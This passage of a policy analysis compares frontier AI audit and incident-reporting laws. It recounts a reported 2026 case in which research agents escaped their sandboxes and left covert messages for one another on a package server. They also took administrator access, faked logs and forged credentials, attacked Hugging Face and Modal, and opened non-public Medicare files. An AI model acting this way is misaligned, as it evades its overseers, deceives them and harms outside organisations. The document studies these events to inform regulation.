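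The bill requires the under secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could make the test more practical. Verifiers could be required to answer narrower questions, such as how long skilled attackers need to get past the safeguards or whether novices with the model do better than novices with a search engine. Without such rules, each verifier would apply the methods in its own plan, and a developer could look for the verifier with the most lenient methods. Licences would also be hard to revoke, because an official could rarely prove that a verified model was below the acceptable level until something had gone wrong.

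### Testing the models themselves

The EU's Code of Practice concentrates on capability evaluation. Its signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

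The Code also provides for testing after release. Signatories give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and agree not to sue the evaluators over good-faith testing. Access to these versions is valuable because a model's refusal reveals little about what it could do if someone removed its safeguards. However, the Code does not require a general outside audit of whether signatories follow their frameworks, so its provisions on testing are stronger than those in the Illinois law, but its provisions on checking compliance are weaker.

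Anthropic's latest legislative proposal would have evaluators register with the US Commerce Department, so officials would at least know who is doing the testing. Registration is a lighter requirement than the FRONTIER Act's licence, which officials grant only after approving an applicant's methods, and it would probably let more evaluators start work sooner.

A good test result shows only that the testers did not find a dangerous ability with the access and time they had. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A law could improve on this with fairly little burden by requiring developers to publish how long the testers had, which version they tested and whether they were free to publish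 everything they found.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, independence and methods, and must create procedures for suspending or ending a designation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". The federal bill uses the same name for its verifiers, but a Californian designation would give a verifier no power over a developer.

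SB 813 began as a much more ambitious bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version in which private bodies would certify AI models and certification would give developers civil immunity. The digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) more precisely describes this protection as a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. A later version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one set would cover compliance with the law and the other would identify systems that substantially exceeded the minimum.

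The legislature dropped both the commission and the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. That seems wise, since a developer that could buy legal protection from a certifier would look for a lenient one. But developers now have little reason to take part beyond the hope that a designated verifier's approval will impress customers and judges.

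The second bill, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not assess their own work, and individuals may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. Anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Every report must describe the gaps in the evidence, which should help readers notice when an audit that looks thorough was based on little access.

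An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans job-seeking only during the audit, so an auditor can treat a company favorably and join it soon afterward. Licensed accountants also meet the bill's independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an official estimate that an earlier version would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

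### Voluntary promises in September 2026

Some developers have offered more access than any American law requires. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it, according to an ANI report that month.

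Evaluators who work inside a company can see decisions as people make them, while a yearly auditor has to reconstruct them from records. But inside evaluators may come to share the company's outlook. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners permanently inside the largest banks and have faced the same worry. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would giving them the right to publish their findings without the company's consent. Since the arrangement is voluntary, the company could also end it when the evaluators become inconvenient.

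On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Microsoft and Amazon, which also publish safety frameworks, were not among the six.

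A frontier AI developer could have an external auditor report to a committee of its board, as companies commonly do for their accounts. The auditor could tell directors if managers were ignoring their own rules, but the public would benefit less unless the company also published the results.

| Scheme | What outsiders check | Who must accept it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | Large developers | From 1 January 2028 |
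| FRONTIER Act audit | Compliance with the framework, and internal controls | Large developers | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Whether controls are adequate | Very large developers | Up to a year after the first suitable licence |
| EU Code | The model's systemic risks | Signatories, with exceptions | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 813 | Risks of an AI system | Nobody | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
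| Embedded evaluators | Depends on each company's arrangement | Nobody; Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged it | Announced September 2026 |
| White House accord | Depends on what each company asks its auditor to do | Nobody; six companies signed | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### How much an audit can prove

Two auditors might both give a developer a clean report even if one read documents the company had selected and the other examined its systems for months. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such reports apart.

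Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as the starting point for all frontier AI. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, accepts fewer of the company's claims without checking them, and looks at risks across the whole organisation. Level 2 is the paper's near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.

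At levels 3 and 4, the auditor must take still less for granted. At level 4, the auditor could rule out that the company was deceiving it about anything important. Nobody can do this yet, and the paper treats both levels as research goals. For now, a developer determined to hide a training run or a bad test result might succeed even against a good auditor.

The paper's 48 contributors come from many institutions, but several work for organisations that test or audit AI and would gain business from its proposals. Its levels are still useful, because auditors who apply them must state how much they had to take on trust. None of the American texts uses them. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have roughly the access that level 2 calls for, while an Illinois auditor could be closer to level 1 if the developer made access difficult.

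The paper also warns that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. It suggests that auditors examine slow-moving matters, such as governance, at regular intervals and look again after a major release or incident. Findings would lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer held. A yearly audit is therefore reasonable for a company's internal procedures but much too infrequent for assessing its latest model.

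### The developer pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Both laws ban payments that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still reward a friendly auditor by hiring it again the next year. The pressure to please the developer is especially strong in a market with so few clients. An auditor that works for two very large developers could lose half its income by upsetting one of them.

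Financial auditing has long had this problem. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. It approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required a new lead partner every five years, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work.

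The company still pays its auditor under this system, and the results are mixed. PCAOB inspectors found at least one serious deficiency in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and in 39% the following year. These figures overstate the usual rate because inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Still, these deficiencies occurred in a profession with detailed standards and a century of practice. The Illinois law requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist yet for the safety of frontier models.

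Better evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual. Others were assigned auditors at random under the regulator's scheme. These auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, and other people repeated some of their measurements. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

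The experiment changed several things together, so how much of the improvement came from the payment alone is unclear. Smokestack emissions are also far easier to measure than a model's capacity for harm, so repeat measurements would be less conclusive for AI. But the main lesson probably still applies, and a common fund would be easy to run for a handful of developers. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee for its register. Congress could add the cost of verification to that fee and let the under secretary assign the verifier.

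*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on alternative payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies, but does not recommend a particular one. It also calls for standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and for a non-profit body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Such a body also needs protection from the firms it oversees. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after hiring staff from the PCAOB and using confidential information to learn which of its audits the inspectors would examine.

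### Few people can do the work

A good auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand machine learning, computer security and the dangers at issue, such as biological weapons. Most people who understand machine learning work for the developers or used to. A strict independence rule can therefore exclude many of the best candidates, while a loose one lets people judge their former colleagues. California's 12-month wait is a reasonable compromise, because it applies only to people who worked on the subject of the audit.

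Large accounting firms could fill some of the gap. They know how to test whether a company follows its procedures, which is most of a compliance audit, but they have less experience judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The FRONTIER Act lets verifiers subcontract specialised work but holds them responsible for the whole report. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests that organisations form groups to combine their expertise.

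The shortage could also disrupt the federal timetable. Every existing very large developer would have one year to hire a verifier, starting when the under secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If that verifier could serve only two developers and no other verifier received a licence in time, the remaining developers would break the law through no fault of their own and face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Congress should make each developer's deadline depend on whether a verifier is available to it. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many verifiers there are and whether they can meet demand. The first report is due within a year of enactment, before any developer could miss the deadline, so Congress should have some warning of a shortage.

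Very large developers would also need both an annual auditor and a verifier, even though the verifier would already assess whether the company follows its framework. Letting the verifier's report replace the audit would free scarce staff for other work.

### Letting outsiders see secrets

An auditor with deep access may hold a copy of a model's weights or a list of its security flaws, which makes the auditor an attractive target for thieves. The auditor may also be easier to steal from than the developer. Companies also worry about their trade secrets, since the same audit firm may also work for a competitor.

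The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act let a developer require auditors to work on its premises and bar them from taking notes or removing copies. These precautions are sensible for weights, which an auditor can usually test without taking a copy. They are more harmful for ordinary records, because an auditor who is not allowed to write down what a test log contained will struggle to defend a critical finding if the company later disputes it.

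California's AB 1405 could conflict with such restrictions because it requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their conclusions for ten years. An auditor examining compliance with both states' laws might have to keep a document that the developer will not let it copy. The two sides could store the evidence on the developer's premises under a seal that neither can break alone, but a law requiring developers to preserve whatever the auditor relied on would be simpler.

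*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests having AI systems summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. A summary is only as trustworthy as the system that writes it, so an auditor should not have to rely on the developer's own model to describe the developer's records.

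## The duty to report incidents and internal risks

Because incidents can happen between scheduled audits, the frontier AI laws also require developers to report certain events to the government soon after they happen. The laws and bills differ on how serious an event must be and how quickly developers must report it. OpenAI's agents caused two events in the summer of 2026 that would have been reportable under some of these laws and bills but probably not under others.

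### Whether somebody has to be hurt

Under SB 53, a developer must report critical safety incidents. AGORA's copy of the statute lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
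- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

In California, loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. If a model copied itself onto servers around the world, the developer would not have to report it under the third item until someone was hurt. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would likewise have no duty to report until the theft led to an injury, and it might never learn that the two were connected. The second item is at least as hard to meet, because a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth item has no harm condition, and it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

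Legislators amended SB 53 to limit some categories of reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature analysis. The change spared developers from reporting minor lapses, but also removed most of the early warning that such reports could provide.

New York's final RAISE text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same four categories. An earlier Senate version required no injury, only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Gluck still attributes that test to RAISE, but the final text doesn't contain those words.

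The FRONTIER Act, in the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website, starts from the same list but drops the injury condition for both stolen weights and loss of control, so any "loss of control of such model" would be reportable. This is a much better trigger, but the bill doesn't define the phrase, so it's unclear whether an agent that briefly ignores an instruction to stop would count. Congress could define loss of control as a model acting outside the limits its developer set, in a way the developer failed to prevent or promptly stop.

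The AI Incident Reporting Act covers far more. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer must report behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". It must also report certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with weapons, even if nothing has happened yet, and near misses in which only luck or somebody else's action prevented serious harm.

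The bill sets no minimum for how serious a case of evading oversight or circumventing safeguards must be before a company has to report it. Models often cheat on tests in small ways, for example by looking up an answer on a public website, and a cautious company might report thousands of such cases. The Commerce Secretary would have to issue guidelines that exclude them, or the important reports could get lost.

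The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. The test is still based on harm, but it covers more than injuries. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company.

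### How fast, and from when

| Law or bill | Who gets the report | Deadline | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
| EU AI Act and Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | Under the Code, the developer learns that its model was involved |
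| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department's under secretary | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Secretary | 7 days | The developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity occurred |

SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 24-hour report goes to the police or, under the state laws, another suitable authority. The Code allows 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents.

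When the reporting deadline starts to run can matter as much as the number of days allowed. A company in California that spends a month investigating strange behaviour could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. The "reasonable belief" wording in New York's law and the federal bills makes that argument much harder.

A developer can't fully explain a complicated incident in 72 hours, so the first report has to be short. SB 53 and RAISE require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Neither requires a follow-up report, although a developer may file an amended one. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires supplementary reports as new information arrives. The Code requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A short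 deadline with compulsory follow-up seems better than California's rule, under which officials wait up to 15 days for what may be the only report.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack back to May, when the company was training several research models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software through an internal server called Artifactory. The agents discovered they could leave messages for one another on this server. On 26 May, one of them made the server fetch data from the internet for it. By 26 June, agents had administrator access to the server.

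On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI treated this as a security incident and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the agents' messages. It then resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. On 9 July one agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and on 11 July agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

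OpenAI was slow to realise that it was the source of the Hugging Face breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted it that day to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that it was the source. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

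This test of the definitions assumes that every law and bill was in force and applied to OpenAI, that the American ones treated the models involved as frontier or covered models, and that nobody was injured. The third category in California and New York then does not apply, because of its injury condition. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules.

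That is probably right, but the category for deception leaves some doubt. The agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, and OpenAI's account describes forged administrator credentials. The exclusion for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of assigned software, not deception of OpenAI. To qualify, the deception must also have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. That would be harder for OpenAI to deny because it has described the attack as evidence that agents can "work around technical controls".

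If the category did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Its public announcement on 21 July would not have replaced that report. SB 53 exempts such reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the attack would almost certainly have counted as a loss of control, because hundreds of agents escaped their isolation and OpenAI did not stop them for days. If the 72 hours for reporting started on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July. But the 72 hours might have started much earlier. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. If that was a loss of control, the deadline would have passed by 3 June, more than five weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. If the 72 hours started with the security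 incident on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, the day before the break-in at Modal.

An official reading an early report might have missed its significance, as OpenAI's managers did, but preparing it could have helped the company itself. The leaders who handled the July crash did not realise how important the messages between agents were, although colleagues had seen some of this activity six weeks earlier. A duty to report gives a company a reason to bring such observations together.

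The AI Incident Reporting Act would have required a report by 27 July. OpenAI could have pointed to the bill's exemption for behaviour that a developer elicits "solely" through a test designed to elicit it. That argument seems weak, since the test included no instruction to attack Hugging Face.

The EU case is less clear because the AI Act's duties apply to providers that place models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, was also involved. It reproduced an exploit and copied private test data into a public dataset. If the breach was serious, OpenAI therefore probably had to report Sol's part in it by 25 July, under the Code's five-day limit. If only the research model had been involved, OpenAI might not have had to report anything to the AI Office.

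SB 1047's author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believed the vetoed bill would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders had opposed that bill, but the company now wants a stronger SB 53. It proposes that developers monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

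This would help, but legislators should add an express duty to report what the monitoring finds. The quoted definition is also too narrow, because it covers only attacks on others. It would leave out the agents gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters between 13 and 19 July, which is at least as worrying. A simpler amendment would delete the injury conditions from SB 53, as the FRONTIER Act does.

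### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

Opening files doesn't injure anyone, so California and New York would require a report only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. Whether the FRONTIER Act would require one depends on what "loss of control" means. An agent that ignored its instructions or got past a barrier OpenAI had set was out of control. But if OpenAI had let the agent browse freely and the portal served the files to anyone who found the address, the company could call this a mistake by an agent still under its control. The AI Incident Reporting Act fits the event better, because it expressly covers attempts to gain unauthorised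 access to systems.

The table uses the same assumptions as before. For the Medicare event, it gives the latest possible deadline, as if OpenAI had learned of the event on 31 August.

| Law or bill | Hugging Face: reportable? | Deadline from 20 July | Medicare: reportable? | Latest possible deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, unless the deception category applies | 4 August | Probably not | 15 September |
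| RAISE | Probably not, for the same reason | 23 July | Probably not | 3 September |
| EU Code | Probably, for GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 July | Only if the model was on the EU market and the breach was serious | 5 September |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | 23 July, or earlier | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" | 3 September |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | 27 July | Probably | 7 September |

If OpenAI learned of the event in August, a report on 10 September would have missed every deadline except possibly California's. It would have met California's only if OpenAI learned of the event on 26 August or later.

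These deadlines are for telling a regulator, however, and none of the reporting duties requires a developer to warn the organisation whose systems its model entered. Under SB 53, officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the statute doesn't mention foreign governments. The victim needs the warning sooner than anyone because it has to change passwords and check for damage. Legislators could easily add a duty to notify the victim within the same 72 hours.

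### Reports on internal use

Both events came from OpenAI's own use of its models rather than from a customer's. A law that applied only from release would not have covered them. SB 53's duty to publish a transparency report starts only at release, and OpenAI never released the research model behind the July attack. But the incident rules in the American texts apply whether or not a developer has released the model.

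SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act also require large developers to send officials a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. These summaries give the government some information about models that the public may not know exist. California lets a developer set a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer communicates it in writing. New York and the federal bill require the regulator to agree to the change, which is safer, because a company could otherwise decide that once a year was reasonable.

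SB 53 requires only a summary and gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the full assessment. What counts as internal use is also unclear. A company that uses a model to write its own software is plainly using it, but the July attack happened during testing, and agents had first got around OpenAI's restrictions during training. A developer could argue that neither testing nor training is "use". Adding the words "training and evaluation" would remove the doubt.

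Even with that wording, the duty might have made little difference in 2026. A summary for April to June would have covered the weeks in which agents first reached the internet and took over the server. But it could include only what OpenAI's assessors knew, and the people who had noticed the problem had not conveyed its significance to senior staff. Regulators could make these summaries more useful by asking each developer to list every time a model got past its isolation during the quarter, however minor it seemed. The observations from late May would then have belonged in a report.

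### Employees who report dangers

Employees may recognise a danger before their company decides it has an incident to report. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such reports.

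Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them. In a court case over retaliation, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have done the same without the report.

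These protections are strong, but they cover only the small group of employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who maintained OpenAI's software server and noticed strange messages on it would probably not be covered. Gluck's comparison also mentions contractors, but the statute refers only to employees, so it may not protect outside testers.

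California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations. Connecticut's long-standing general statute similarly protects people who report a suspected violation of law to a public body. Such laws offer less protection to people who report dangerous but legal conduct, which still includes much risky AI research. RAISE has no section on whistleblowers, though New York's general labour law also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

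Even a covered employee might have struggled to qualify for SB 53's protection in May 2026. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic risk, and agents leaving notes on a server would have looked more like a nuisance than a threat to 50 lives. Sen. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a federal bill with a lower bar, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger fell short of SB 53's scale.

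Neither the AI Incident Reporting Act nor the FRONTIER Act's reporting provisions protect whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public submit a confidential incident report, as SB 53 already does, so an employee could use that channel. But in a small team the employer may guess who wrote the report, and confidentiality would then offer little protection.

### What other developers can learn

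Incident reports can prevent a similar accident only if the people who could cause it learn about the first one. SB 53 keeps the reports confidential, but from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year. New York's first summary is due on 1 January 2028, and the FRONTIER Act sets the same date for a federal one. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to have effects across the United States and abroad, so other states may copy the format of its first summary.

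Incident summaries are hard to anonymize because there are so few developers. A summary that described a swarm of agents on a package server would immediately identify the company, but one that mentioned only an incident during internal testing would be too vague to learn from. Officials will probably disclose too little, since the statute also requires them to leave out trade secrets and anything that could compromise a developer's cybersecurity.

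OpenAI's voluntary publications on the July attack were much more useful. Fortune (2026) described a 37-page report from the company and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups. Any developer that lets isolated agents install software through an internal server could read how the agents abused OpenAI's server and check its own. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. A rival could respond by giving its agents an acceptable way to give up.

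Voluntary publication has limits too. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the weeks when agents first learned to communicate and reach the internet. A company might publish far less if it expected a lawsuit like the one California has since brought against OpenAI.

To encourage candour, the AI Incident Reporting Act would prevent anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and would prevent governments from using the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. The Act makes exceptions for responding to a risk to public safety or national security and for enforcing the reporting duty itself. Victims could also still sue using evidence they found independently. These protections seem a fair exchange for early and honest reports, except for the restriction on regulation. If a report revealed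 a serious but not urgent weakness, the developer might argue that officials could not use the report to impose stricter rules on that company.

Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others in aviation, removed identifying details and published the accounts for the whole industry. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Removing identifying details protects a pilot because there are hundreds of thousands of others, but it wouldn't conceal which of five or ten AI companies had made a report. With so few companies, however, a regulator could send the technical details directly to every frontier developer under a duty of secrecy and publish a version later.

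New York may be able to start without another statute, because RAISE lets its new office consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information" and other material that would improve safety and transparency. The office could require a full technical account after each incident, although the injury condition would still exclude an attack like the one in July from most of RAISE's categories.

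## Duties that restrict development or release

A developer that publishes a framework, accepts audits and reports incidents can still decide what to train and when to release it. Several proposals would limit that freedom. The lightest is a duty of reasonable care, under which a company chooses its own precautions but has to defend them. Others would have the government write safety standards, test models before release or order a company to stop. The strictest is a licensing requirement, under which a company could not train or release a model until officials agreed.

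None of the three state laws imposes duties like these. But the federal government restricted one company, Anthropic, twice in the first half of 2026, using powers that Congress had created for other purposes.

### A duty of reasonable care

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. A Senate aide told Reuters that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A few days later, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the Commerce Secretary might gain the power to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. The talks stalled before the end of the month.

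Courts have long applied a duty of care to drivers, doctors and manufacturers. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. In its modern form, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it lowers the probability of an accident, and L is the loss the accident would cause.

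Suppose isolating a server properly would cost a developer $2 million in delays and lower the chance of a $5 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The precaution prevents $5 million in losses on average, so a careful company would take it. If the precaution lowered the chance by only 1 in 10,000, it would prevent $500,000 in losses on average, and the company could reasonably skip it.

This test is stricter in one way than the FRONTIER Act's test for verifiers, which compares a model's total benefits with its total risks. A very useful model could pass the federal test without the isolated server. Under a duty of care, a developer could not use the model's usefulness to justify leaving out a cheap precaution. The duty is also somewhat easier to apply, because some precautions cost so little that almost any plausible probability of harm justifies them.

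A duty of care can keep up with new technology without new regulations. Unlike a duty to follow one's own framework, it would also bind a company whose framework promises very little. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 contained such a duty of care.

The usual objection is that nobody knows in advance what "reasonable" means. A developer might learn only years later, from a jury that already knew about the disaster, that its precautions were inadequate. Industry practice is only a partial guide. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried radios. An AI developer could likewise be careless even if its rivals did the same. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by listing precautions that every developer must at least consider, such as isolating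 test environments and securing weights.

Negligence cases normally begin after somebody has been hurt, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. The most useful part of the Senate idea is therefore the power to request proof, which would let officials ask about a weakness before anyone exploited it. However, the reported wording refers to the design of products, which leaves out models that were never meant to be products, such as the research model behind the July attack on Hugging Face. A duty to take care in developing, testing and using models would cover them.

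### Standards set by government

On 16 September, while those talks were under way, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for more. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and included Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published and signed, they asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory and enforceable safety standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to go further.

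The signatories argue that technology companies have repeatedly shown they can't be trusted to write their own safety rules. The letter mentions the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, but it doesn't identify a standard that would have prevented any of the incidents. It could have proposed, for example, that agents under test must not be able to reach the internet through a shared server, with regular checks to confirm this. That rule would have addressed the weakness that OpenAI's agents exploited.

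ARI's blueprint describes how such standards might work. Each developer would first file a framework. The regulator would then set minimum standards for all developers, drawing on what the best companies already promise, technical analysis from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independent research and inspection findings. It would repeat this on a fixed cycle. The standards would cover internal use as well as public release, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

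If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, development or deployment would halt until they resolved the dispute. This rule is much stricter than anything in the FRONTIER Act. It would give the developer a strong reason to settle quickly, but it would also let an official stop a model for weeks by continuing to disagree. A deadline for the regulator's decision would limit that danger.

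The usual objection is that officials know less than the companies. ARI would address this by having developers contribute evidence. A less obvious problem is that when one company demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator may require it of everyone in the next cycle. A company that has already paid for the safeguard may welcome this, because its rivals would have to pay too. But a company might also keep quiet about a promising but expensive method to avoid being forced to use it everywhere.

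The leading developers no longer oppose federal legislation in principle. ARI reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for it, and that OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September. They could support a federal law and still resist letting officials decide what counts as safe.

Government-written standards also have a bipartisan precedent. In December 2024, Republican US senator Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It would have given a new office in the Commerce Department a year to write binding standards for adversarial testing. The federal cybersecurity agency, working with the National Security Agency, would have set or chosen standards for protecting model weights. These rules would have covered only chemical,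 biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, not loss of control. The bill lapsed about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

### Testing by government before release

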